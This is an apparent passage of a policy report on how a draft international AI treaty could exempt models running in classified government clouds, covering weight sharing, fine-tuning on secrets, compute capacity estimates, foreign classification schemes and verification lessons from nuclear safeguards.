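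Shared weights make the boundary close to useless against dangers like unsupervised AI research. The drafter can keep the exemption from covering rules on these dangers, either by making them duties that attach to the model or by stating that they apply to all instances. The environment test is better suited to duties whose value grows with the number of instances that comply.

### Five degrees of sharing

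The weights on the two sides of the boundary may be identical, unrelated or something in between. This affects how much an evaluator outside the boundary can learn about the model inside it, and whether that model's weights could later go to civilian users.

| What the two sides share | What a civilian evaluation shows about the classified copy | Whether the weights can return to civilian use |
|---|---|---|
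| Identical weights | The abilities of that version | Yes; the same file is already outside |
| Identical weights with other filters | The abilities of that version, if testers switched the civilian filters off | Yes, though the filters may have to stay |
| Identical weights plus a small add-on layer | The abilities of the base model | The base model can; a layer trained on secrets can't |
| A common starting point, then fine-tuning on classified data | A rough guide to general abilities | Not without an official decision to release them |
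| Nothing; training from scratch inside | Almost nothing | Only if officials are satisfied that they contain no secrets |

When the weights are identical, testing the copy outside the classified cloud is practically a test of the copy inside. Matching fingerprints of the two files could show that they are the same. If the Secret cloud is two versions behind, however, the developer's latest safety report describes a different model, so an agreement should require developers to keep each old version's test results for as long as anyone runs that version.

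A model's weights can stay identical even when it works with secret documents every day. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a protected library for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. In the notation *f*(*x*; *w*), the secrets are in the text *x* and never enter the weights *w*. An analyst can ask for the latest count of warships in the Persian Gulf and get an answer from classified reports without changing the weights. The library, the question and any saved answer are classified, but the weights aren't, because they contain nothing from the reports.

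Changing the filters also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can mislead an evaluator. If a public chatbot refuses testers' request for an attack plan, the refusal may come from a filter, and a copy without that filter might answer. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using it instead of Claude Gov, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In its order, the court didn't say whether a filter or the model's training was responsible. To learn anything about a less restricted copy, testers need access to the weights with the filters off. Returning such weights to civilian use is easy, but a filter might itself reveal secrets, for example if it blocks the names of covert programmes.

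### Add-on layers

A developer can specialise a model without rewriting its weights by adding an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the model's calculations. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, the developer freezes a large grid of the original weights, *W*, and trains two thin grids, *B* and *A*. The adapted model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If *B* has 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 10,000 columns, together they hold 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as *W*.

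An adapter is a small file, but it can change a model's behaviour a great deal. It might teach the model the format of military reports, or stop it from refusing questions about explosives. A civilian evaluation of the base model is still useful for describing what the adapter's makers started with, but it can't show that the adapted model is equally safe.

Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the base weights can serve civilians again, and in practice a civilian copy has been running all along. An adapter trained on classified files has to stay inside the classified cloud. *SerenAI* (2026), which describes a system that can run on a customer's own premises, recommends much the same for private customers. Each customer's adapter should stay with that customer, with a list of its training data, and the operator should test whether users can extract that data.

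This works only while the two parts are separate files. Engineers often add *BA* to *W* and save the result as one new grid, because the merged model runs faster. If that merged file left the classified cloud, anyone with the public weights could subtract *W* and recover the adapter's contribution, *BA*.

### Fine-tuning on classified data

When a developer fine-tunes all of a model's weights on classified documents, the fine-tuning leaves no separate part to remove. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies in a similar position let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document used in the fine-tuning.

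When a model is fine-tuned on several documents, only people allowed to read all of them may use it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cho may read one report, Ann and Ben a second, and Ben and Cho a third. Only Ben may use a model fine-tuned on all three. Adding a document either shrinks the group of permitted users or leaves it unchanged. Since people without clearances may not read any classified document, fine-tuning on even one rules out civilian use.

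Bhatt and colleagues are so strict because they don't trust the alternatives. A model can repeat its training text word for word or reveal its substance in a paraphrase, and a filter that looks for names and numbers can't identify which documents an answer drew on. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the result, allows some leakage and protects large groups of related records poorly unless the model becomes much less useful. A military plan may be spread over hundreds of files, and protecting each file separately wouldn't necessarily protect the plan. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on their approach, but their concern doesn't depend on the product.

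A contractor's blog post, *Securing Sensitive AI*, states flatly that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. A government could make exceptions by declassifying the training data or by deciding, after testing, that the risk of a leak was acceptable. Until then, a cautious security officer would treat the whole weights file as classified.

A civilian evaluation becomes much less informative once the model is fine-tuned on classified data. The fine-tuned model probably keeps most of its general abilities, so a test of the original gives a reasonable first estimate of whether it can write software or solve chemistry problems. But that test provides little evidence about whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, or how well it does the work it learned from the classified data. People with clearances would have to run a new test to find out. And since a lot of fine-tuning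 falls below the draft treaty's reporting threshold, other governments might never learn that the fine-tuned model exists.

### The plans to train on secrets

In the spring of 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing this kind of training, in which AI companies would use copies of existing models to train military versions on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become part of the models. Until then, language models could read classified data but not learn from it.

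The report relied on an unnamed US defence official. Both accounts describe a plan, and neither shows that training on secrets had begun. A Pentagon official told German in April that the department wanted AI tools at all classification levels, but declined to discuss timing or architecture.

The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Weights from that trial could in principle return to civilian use, although contracts or export rules might prevent it. The next stage would produce weights that could not return to civilian use, even if the two models looked alike from outside and were built from the same commercial model.

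Secrecy inside the government may slow the plan more than any treaty would. Aalok Mehta, who has led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department shared one model, people might get information above their clearance. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs a company that prepares data for AI systems, gave German the example of an analyst working on Iraq. She has no need to read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology, but she might learn the sources' names from a model trained on everything.

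The obvious way around this is to train separate models for separate groups. Bhatt and colleagues describe the trade-off: the more documents a model learns from, the fewer people may use it, so a model for everyone can learn only from documents everyone may read. An intelligence agency that followed this rule would end up with many models, each trained on a different set of files. If an agreement required a fresh evaluation after fine-tuning, the agency would need dozens of classified evaluations for what the public knows as one commercial model. Retrieval avoids most of this, because one set of weights can serve every group while the software gives each group access to different documents. This is a practical reason to expect identical weights on both sides to remain common, even if the Pentagon trains some models on classified data.

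### Training from scratch inside

If a government trains a model from scratch inside a classified region, the shared-weights argument does not apply because there is no civilian copy to evaluate. Outside testers could make guesses about the model by studying others of similar size, but the guesses would be poor if the training data or methods were new.

Officials could return the weights to civilian use only if they were confident that the weights contained no secrets. They could plausibly be confident about a model trained entirely on public text, which a government might build in a classified facility to protect its methods. Civilian use of a model trained on intelligence reports from the start would require something like declassifying the reports.

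This is scientifically the cleanest separation between a military model and a civilian one. It would also trouble other governments most, because they could no longer infer anything about the classified model from a product they could buy. The training limit and the duty to report the run would still apply under the draft clause.

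## Who grants the label and how much it could cover

Under the draft clause, a government exempts an AI system by approving the machines it runs on for classified information and listing them. The approving officials work for the government that gains from the approval, and no other party to the agreement has a say in the decision.

When a government accredits a data centre for classified work, the act of accrediting it makes the label true. Other governments could challenge a false description, such as calling a bakery a barracks. They may suspect that a data centre was accredited to escape the agreement, but they can't accuse the government of lying about the label.

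The exempt zone, meaning all the computing capacity that the exemption places beyond the agreement's rules, grows whenever officials accredit more machines. Officials can also enlarge it by relaxing the conditions so that more machines pass, or by classifying more work, which brings in the models that do it. They may not need to classify anything, because the draft clause requires that a government permit secrets on the machines, not that the machines hold any.

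The US executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. It doesn't stop them from classifying a sensitive research programme and welcoming the exemption as a side effect, and a president can amend the order. The exempt zone would also grow if governments acted in good faith. A government worried that foreign spies might steal its best models has a sound reason to move them into classified data centres, and an outsider could not tell whether it moved them for that reason or to avoid the agreement.

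### Criteria that one party can change

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 shows how easily a government can loosen its own approval process. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy lists authorities to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on testing, certification and contracting. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In remarks published by the US Air Force's Air University, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

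The detailed steps for authorizing a system are largely department policy, so the board could probably waive many of them. An authority to operate that an official signed after a week of checks would satisfy the draft clause just as well as one that took a year.

The department wants speed, and nothing suggests that anyone there had a treaty in mind. It has loosened other security rules for similar reasons. In July, the Department of War (2026) suspended the second phase of a cybersecurity certification scheme for its contractors, four months before the phase was due to begin. That scheme is separate from cloud accreditation, and contractors must still assess themselves.

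DISA, meanwhile, made part of its cloud guide stricter when it replaced the January 2025 edition on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) explains that anyone at a cloud company with access to the systems now counts as an administrator and needs a background check called a Tier 3 investigation at IL4, IL5 and IL6. InfusionPoints sells compliance services and has some interest in making the rules sound demanding, but it is clear enough that they have become stricter.

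So the criteria changed in both directions within six months, for reasons unrelated to any agreement. They will probably keep changing. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires an annual review of key guidance across the national security agencies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

A treaty could require conditions at least as strict as those in force when the parties signed. This would be workable for IL6, because DISA publishes its guide. It would be much harder above Secret, where other parties wouldn't know what the conditions had been.

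### What holds a government back

Money is the most obvious limit on how much the label could cover. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress still had to agree, but officials were already moving $800 million from other budgets.

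Classification seems to add little to the price of an AI data centre. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for the US government, or about $38 million a megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates $6.4 billion for a 170-megawatt commercial site in Inner Mongolia, also about $38 million a megawatt. The match is partly coincidence, since the projects use different chips in different countries and some of Amazon's capacity will be unclassified. Still, the figures suggest that cost limits how much capacity a government can build more than which label it can give that capacity.

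Staff are scarcer than money in some places. Constantin says that clearance, not chips, limits CoreWeave's plan to install its AI cloud in sealed intelligence facilities. The May report describes agencies that were short of chips, but the two accounts can both be true because CoreWeave's chips were in commercial buildings and the agencies needed them in classified ones. Companies can't quickly convert a commercial data centre for classified work, and they don't control how fast the government investigates their engineers or clears their buildings.

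Because of the shortage, the CIA, the NSA and other agencies on classified clouds could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which needed Nvidia's liquid-cooled Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies could use unclassified networks for certain problems instead, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. Under the environment test, that work would count as civilian, so an agency that moved it there to get a better model would give up the exemption.

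That pressure may ease. The January strategy makes delivery of the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases, and the June memorandum orders construction of high-security computing facilities that can run future AI at scale. Some delay will remain, because the memorandum also requires prior approval for any modification to an AI system the armed forces depend on.

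A company that moved its whole business into accredited data centres to escape the agreement would lose its commercial customers, and that loss is the strongest check on such a move. No company can sell a chatbot to the public from an IL6 cloud, because the public may not use the machines. This makes the environment test much harder to abuse than a rule based on purpose, at least for consumer services.

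It offers little protection against growth that the government wants anyway. The NNSA cloud and the Secret cloud for contractors both opened even though no treaty made them attractive. Amazon suggests training models on sensitive data as one use of the contractor cloud.

The check also fails for training. A model has no customers while it is being trained, so a developer loses no sales by training it inside a classified perimeter, provided that officials later allow the weights to be moved out.

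### The size of the exempt zone

Amazon announced its 1.3-gigawatt plan in November 2025 and expected to break ground in 2026. It will spread the capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, but hasn't published how much each will get. GovCloud is unclassified, so its share would fall outside an exemption for classified environments.

A rough calculation shows what such capacity could do. If *P* is the electrical power available and *p* the power needed per chip, there are *P*/*p* chips. Multiplying by each chip's speed *r*, the fraction *u* of that speed that a real training run achieves, and the time *t* gives the total number of operations:

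*C* = (*P*/*p*) × *r* × *u* × *t*

The assumed values are 2 kilowatts for *p*, 10^15 operations a second for *r*, 40% for *u* and 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, for *t*. The value of *r* is about the speed of an Nvidia H100, which draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility needs about 2.44 times the power of its chips, because of other processors, networking, cooling and losses. That gives 1.7 kilowatts for each H100, so 2 kilowatts leaves a small margin.

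By comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, and so places extra duties on its provider, if training the model took more than 10^25 operations.

| Capacity used | Chips | Operations in 100 days | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.3 gigawatts | 650,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 225 |
| One third | 217,000 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 75 |
| 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 35 |

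The last row corresponds to the only public figure for the classified part. In August 2026, Amazon said that it and Nvidia planned to put 100,000 of Nvidia's chips on infrastructure for work at IL6 and above. It didn't say whether these chips are part of the 1.3 gigawatts. Chips delivered over the next few years will be much faster than an H100, so the row's estimate is probably too low.

Real data centres suggest the other rows are cautious too. Huawei's site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 824 megawatts, and Epoch AI projected it would have the computing power of a million H100s by November, or about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At Abilene's ratio, 1.3 gigawatts would supply about 5.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Both ratios leave out cooling, and Amazon doesn't say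 whether its figure includes it.

The largest AI data centre now operating, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon's planned government capacity is about a quarter larger, but it is spread across regions more than a thousand miles apart, and a developer would struggle to use them all for one training run. The one-third row is a better guide to what a single government project might achieve, though the third is an assumption, not an estimate of the classified share.

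Even so, 7.5 × 10^26 operations is about 1.5 times the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, which was xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate it calls speculative. Companies disclose less than they used to, and some newer models have probably taken more.

Under the same assumptions, fewer than 3,000 chips could reach the EU threshold in 100 days, which is under half a percent of Amazon's plan. The split between GovCloud and the classified part is unknown. But unless almost all the new capacity goes to GovCloud, the classified part will be able to train models that the EU considers large enough for special duties.

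### An exemption for training

The draft clause exempts only running instances, so a training limit would still apply inside a Top Secret region. A defence ministry might ask for training to be exempted too, especially since the Pentagon plans to let companies train models on classified data. The figures are a strong reason to refuse that request.

If an agreement adopted Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations but exempted training in accredited environments, the 100,000 chips planned for IL6 and above could pass the limit in about seven hours. In about five months, they could match the compute used to train Grok 4. Everyone else would have to stop training at the limit, so governments and their contractors would build the world's most capable AI in the exempt environments.

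The same capacity would look modest in today's market. Epoch AI projects that a single Meta data centre will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s in early 2028. A training limit would bar those commercial chips from frontier training but leave the classified ones unrestricted, so the exemption would become more valuable as the agreement became stricter for civilians.

A developer could use the exemption by winning a defence contract, training a model on public text inside a classified region, and asking officials to release the weights. Amazon already lists model training and customisation among the services that agencies will get with the new capacity. An agreement could forbid the release, but the government would still hold a model that the limit was supposed to prevent.

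The legitimate need is much smaller, because armed forces can get specialised models by fine-tuning. About 10^23 operations would be enough to fine-tune a trillion-weight model on nearly 17 billion tokens of secret reports, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. If negotiators had to concede something on training, they could exempt classified fine-tuning of up to 10^23 operations from the duty to hand over data and keep the limit on large runs unchanged.

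An exemption that covers only the use of models also has a scale problem, though a milder one. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight. If one third of Amazon's planned capacity ran a trillion-weight model at 10% of its chips' full speed, it could process about 940 billion tokens a day. That is 47 times the 20 billion that Breaking Defense reported for Maven in one day. Armed forces may well find uses for all of that capacity, but it could also run large numbers of AI agents doing AI research, one of the activities for which a single exempt copy can matter most.

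### Labels in other countries

China's system looks fairly similar to the American one. Its Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, recognises three grades of secret, *juemi*, *jimi* and *mimi*, or roughly top secret, secret and confidential. Organisations must protect a computer system according to the grade of the secrets on it, a practice called graded protection (*fenji baohu*). The system may enter service only after passing an inspection, and nobody may connect a classified computer to the internet. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, makes its own detailed rules for them.

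A drafter could easily pick the wrong Chinese label. The police ministry runs another scheme, *dengji baohu*, which English texts also call graded or multi-level protection. It has five levels and covers ordinary networks, including those of banks and commercial cloud companies. A clause exempting systems "under graded protection" might exempt much of Chinese business.

The right label is also broad, since Chinese state secrets can concern the economy, science and technology, or criminal investigations, as well as defence and diplomacy. The draft clause counts only information whose disclosure would harm national defence or foreign relations, but Chinese officials would decide which of their secrets qualified, just as American officials would for theirs.

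The Chinese military, like the American one, uses models that began as civilian products. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some from the military's main research academy, had adapted Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. In 2025 Reuters found a series of military purchasing notices that mentioned DeepSeek. These documents show what the military wanted to try or buy, but very little about where it runs the models. Because anyone can download the weights, an army unit could install a copy on its own classified computers without the developer knowing. There would be no contract with the developer and no announcement from a cloud company. Other governments can use Amazon's press releases to roughly estimate American classified capacity, but they have no comparable figures for China's.

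Britain classifies government information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Official covers nearly all routine government work, much of it on ordinary commercial clouds. Amazon reports that the tax authority is moving three of its data centres to AWS. If a treaty exempted every environment approved for information at any of these levels, the tax authority's chatbot could count as a military system. The definition in paragraph 4 of the draft clause prevents most such results.

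For higher levels, Britain's intelligence agencies reportedly hired AWS in 2021, and the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google in 2025 for a cloud cut off from the internet. But the ministry began replacing formal accreditation in 2023 with an approach called Secure by Design, in which the people responsible for a project manage its security risks throughout its life. Britain might therefore have no document that would satisfy a clause requiring an accreditation certificate.

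Australia presents the opposite problem, because information classified as Protected, the level below Secret and Top Secret, can be held in commercial data centres. Agencies may put it on commercial cloud services that have undergone a security assessment, and some of those services run in AWS and Microsoft regions that ordinary businesses also use. If any of the Protected information concerned defence, Australia could argue that the draft clause exempted a shared commercial region. Its planned Top Secret cloud is a much clearer case. The government announced in 2024 that it would spend at least A$2 billion over a decade on purpose-built data centres that an AWS subsidiary will operate.

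Most states have no commercial classified cloud, but the draft clause lets them list their own classified servers. Costa Rica, which has no army, might have nothing to list. For such states, agreeing to an exemption mainly means permitting other states to use it.

A small state could still have a great deal of computing power to label. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, which the Emirati company G42 owns, will have computing power equivalent to two million H100s by 2028, three times the number of chips in the worked example. The site is commercial, and there is no sign that anyone wants to make it classified. But if every party may accredit machines on its territory by its own rules, a government could offer the label to foreign developers, much as some countries offer their flags to foreign ships. The clause should at least require that the party granting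 the label uses the machines for its own classified work.

### Why American levels would exempt only Americans

If the treaty defined a military instance as one running "at Impact Level 6 or above", only the United States could use the exemption. That authorization depends on a US federal contract and US staff, so a Chinese ministry could not get it, and neither could an Australian intelligence agency for its own Top Secret cloud.

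Adding "or an equivalent national level" would only shift the dispute to which levels are equivalent. China might call *jimi* the equivalent of Secret, and the United States could hardly check, because China doesn't publish the detailed technical standards for its classified systems. The two countries also classify information under different laws, so even levels with the same name could cover different work.

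A functional definition describes what the environment must be like without relying on names. The draft clause already does this when it refers to listed machines and written permission to process classified information. It would need more detail to exclude a shared region in Sydney or a commercial site that merely holds a certificate. The definition could require that the machines serve only government bodies and vetted contractors, and that every outside connection pass through approved encryption. Britain could replace "written permission" with any documented decision by a responsible official.

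These conditions would make the loss of commercial customers a treaty requirement, which a national board could not waive. But they would not limit how much capacity a government may accredit, and the parties would have to interpret technical words such as "share" for machines that nobody has designed yet.

With national lists in an annex, each party would instead name its exempt environments. A list settles which machines are exempt on a given date, however the country labels its classified information. India did something comparable for its nuclear programme. Under a 2006 plan, it put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built and under construction, on a civilian list open to international inspection and left the other eight off. Other governments knew which existing reactors were open to inspection, but India kept the right to decide which future reactors would be civilian, so it controlled how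 large the uninspected part could become.

The same question would arise about additions to AI lists. If the other parties had to approve each one, a rival could block a new military data centre, and the major powers would be unlikely to sign. If a party only had to give notice, it could still enlarge the exempt zone by itself, but the others would know. Some locations, including that of Amazon's first Secret region, are secret, so governments might insist on a confidential annex.

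Under mutual recognition, each party would examine the others' accreditation systems and accept the results as equal to its own. Allies already do this. Their agreements for exchanging classified information often include a table that matches one country's levels to another's. About thirty countries, not including China or Russia, also accept each other's basic security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement.

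Mutual recognition would require rivals to show each other how they protect their secrets, which conflicts with the purpose of an exemption meant to protect secrets. It would also focus on whether British computers are secure, which an ally needs to know before sending Britain a secret file. A treaty partner wants to know whether a data centre is really military and how big it is, and a partner that is also a rival may prefer its security to be weak.

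A functional definition and national lists work better together than either does alone. The definition limits what a party may list, so a commercial cloud region can't qualify just because its government says so, and the list shows the other parties which machines that party has claimed. Before signing, each government would have a reason to list more machines than it needs, in case additions became harder later, so negotiators should exchange their opening lists before they agree on the exemption.

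## Whether other states could check the boundary

A list of exempt machines is useful to other governments only if they can check whether it is accurate. They would want to know whether a data centre is in the exempt zone, how much computing it holds, and what runs there. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart follows a similar sequence, from where AI chips are to how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. A government that refused to discuss what runs in its classified cloud might still disclose which data centres are exempt and how much computing they hold.

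Whether a site is exempt depends on whether an official has signed its accreditation. Accreditation doesn't change how the building looks from above, so other states have to start from the notified list of exempt sites. With limited access, they could check whether a site meets the conditions for listing. For example, an inspector standing outside a locked cage can see whether every cable leaving it goes through approved encryption equipment, without reading a classified file.

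Satellites can roughly measure a large site, but they show almost nothing about what it computes. Harack thinks even cyber attacks and intelligence operations are unlikely to give one state reliable, continuing access to the details of a rival's computations.

| Question | From outside | With limited access | What a state would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the site exempt? | Nothing that reveals an accreditation | A comparison with the list and the conditions for listing | The accreditation papers for its most secret systems |
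| How much computing does it hold? | A rough estimate for large sites | Chip counts, serial numbers and power readings | Free movement among the racks |
| What runs there? | Very little | Evidence about large training runs; a match with a known model | Users' questions, the answers, and weights trained on secrets |

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) similarly sort the available methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules for advanced hardware.

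Under the draft clause, only model duties apply inside the exempt zone, so nobody has to inspect the filters or logs there. Other parties need to know that nobody is using the exempt chips for a prohibited training run. If the agreement requires developers to test their models, the other parties also need to know that the models inside the zone have passed.

### Uranium for submarines

Nuclear inspectors have had to deal with a military exemption for more than fifty years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons but allows them to use nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian material under safeguards agreements based on a model called INFCIRC/153 (IAEA, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, 1972).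 A committee of the agency's board negotiated paragraph 14 of the model to deal with the military uses that the NPT allows, according to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna (VCDNP, 2023).

A state that wants to take uranium out of inspection for a submarine must first inform the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must also make clear that it hasn't promised elsewhere to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that it won't make explosives with it while inspections are suspended. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances of the suspension.

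While nuclear material is exempt from inspection, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, and of any exports. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA text limits the agency's consent to matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and says it "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

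This is close to the bargain the draft clause needs. The state discloses how much it has moved into the military category but keeps the use secret. The model agreement also exempts small amounts without requiring a military reason. A state may ask to keep outside the normal inspections up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with the uranium weighted by its enrichment. The 16-chip threshold in the draft AI treaties serves a similar purpose.

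Critics have long called paragraph 14 a loophole. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb, and a submarine reactor that uses such fuel can hold much more. A government could announce a submarine programme, withdraw the fuel, and build weapons before inspectors saw it again. Paragraph 14 requires the government to promise not to do this but provides no way to check. This problem became more pressing when Brazil, which is developing a nuclear submarine, and Australia, which plans to acquire several, opened talks with the IAEA about arrangements under paragraph 14.

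The gap would be hard to close completely because no navy wants foreign inspectors aboard its submarines. But the agency at least knows how much fuel is missing from the civilian stock and can ask for an account of it later.

### India's list of reactors

India's 2006 nuclear separation plan drew a boundary around whole facilities. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. The United States offered it civilian nuclear trade if it separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and opened the civilian ones to IAEA inspection. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) said this was difficult because the weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power and was "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme". Military AI has a similar relationship to commercial AI.

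According to IPCS, an Indian research institute, the plan's criteria covered location as well as use. A civilian facility could no longer do work of strategic significance, and it couldn't be in a "larger hub of strategic significance". An ordinary power reactor might therefore stay off the civilian list because of the facilities around it.

*Nuclear separation plan update* (2006) gives the order in which India would open its 14 reactors to inspection.

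| Year | Reactors | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Tarapur 1 and 2; Rajasthan 1 and 2; Kudankulam 1 and 2 | 6 |
| 2007 | Rajasthan 5 | 7 |
| 2008 | Rajasthan 6 | 8 |
| 2010 | Rajasthan 3 and 4 | 10 |
| 2012 | Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 12 |
| 2014 | Narora 1 and 2 | 14 |

These reactors produced about 65% of India's nuclear energy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). However, the four reactors at Tarapur and Rajasthan in the first group were already under inspection. IPCS also counts the two then under construction at Kudankulam as already covered, so by its count the plan added only eight.

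India also left out its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. The government told the Parliament of India (2006) that it didn't want to place "any encumbrances" on that programme. It also said the plan would not constrain India in building new civilian or military facilities, because India kept the right to classify future reactors.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the plan offered less assurance than the comprehensive inspections most countries accept. It also warned that the number of reactors on the list was a poor measure of the plan's worth, because some types of facility are more dangerous than others. An AI list would have the same weakness if governments reported only the number of data centres on each side of the boundary. One exempt site with 100,000 chips matters far more than fifty server rooms, so the list should give computing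 capacity.

A later Belfer Center paper, *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, argues that the plan produced inspected civilian facilities, uninspected civilian facilities, and military facilities, with overlaps that outsiders can't see clearly. The environment test would also create an uninspected civilian category, including any battery research in the US nuclear security agency's Secret cloud.

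### Chips can be counted, but copies can't

The IAEA's main tool is accounting. For each part of a nuclear plant, inspectors compare the records with what they measure:

*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

*B* is the material at the beginning of the period, *R* is what the plant received, *S* is what it shipped out, and *E* is what inspectors find at the end. *M* is the material unaccounted for.

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 100 and ships 80. Inspectors should find 520 kilograms. If someone has secretly taken 30 for a military project, they find 490, and *M* is 30. If the state had declared the 30 kilograms under paragraph 14, *S* would be 110 and *M* would be zero. The agency would also know that those 30 kilograms were outside its inspections.

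An inspector cannot use the same calculation to track weights. If an engineer copies a company's only copy of a model into a Secret cloud, the company still has its copy, so *M* is zero however many copies the engineer makes. An inspector also cannot confirm that a government has deleted its last copy, since another may be on a disk in a safe.

Like uranium, a chip can't be in two places at once, so moving one from a commercial cloud to a classified one leaves a gap in the civilian inventory. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also compare the inventories with production records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need.

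Chips are in one way easier to count than uranium. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, while uranium passes through pipes and tanks where every measurement has some error. But a chip can switch from translating documents to training a model without leaving its rack, so counting chips shows how large the exempt zone is but not what a government does with it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposals on computing for similar reasons. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure of AI, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to track. The draft clause fits this approach because it also relies on machines.

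### Checking a declaration of chips

Under a chip declaration, each government would tell the treaty's inspectors how many chips it had at each exempt site and give their types and serial numbers in confidence. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, even though this could help an enemy target them.

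Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes none of the missing ones is roughly 0.99^*n*, or about 5% for a sample of 300. The host could bring the selected chips to a room near the entrance, so inspectors wouldn't have to walk among the classified racks. A chip's working memory empties when the power is off, so a removed chip wouldn't still contain a model.

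The same method could catch a government that listed 100,000 chips as exempt and secretly moved some of them elsewhere. It couldn't find chips the government never declared, so other states would have to rely on satellites, sales records and intelligence to find those.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, estimate what an outsider could see of sites of different sizes. The last column of the table shows how long each site would need to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues, using the same assumptions as the earlier capacity calculation.

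| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What an outsider sees | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment too large for an ordinary building of that size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 290 days |

Satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but a 1-megawatt site could break the proposed limit in a month. Satellites are more useful for detecting frontier training, because even 10,000 chips would need about four years to match the training run for xAI's Grok 4.

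The 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research, which used a computer program to examine satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the sample contained ordinary data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say other states couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if a government actively concealed it.

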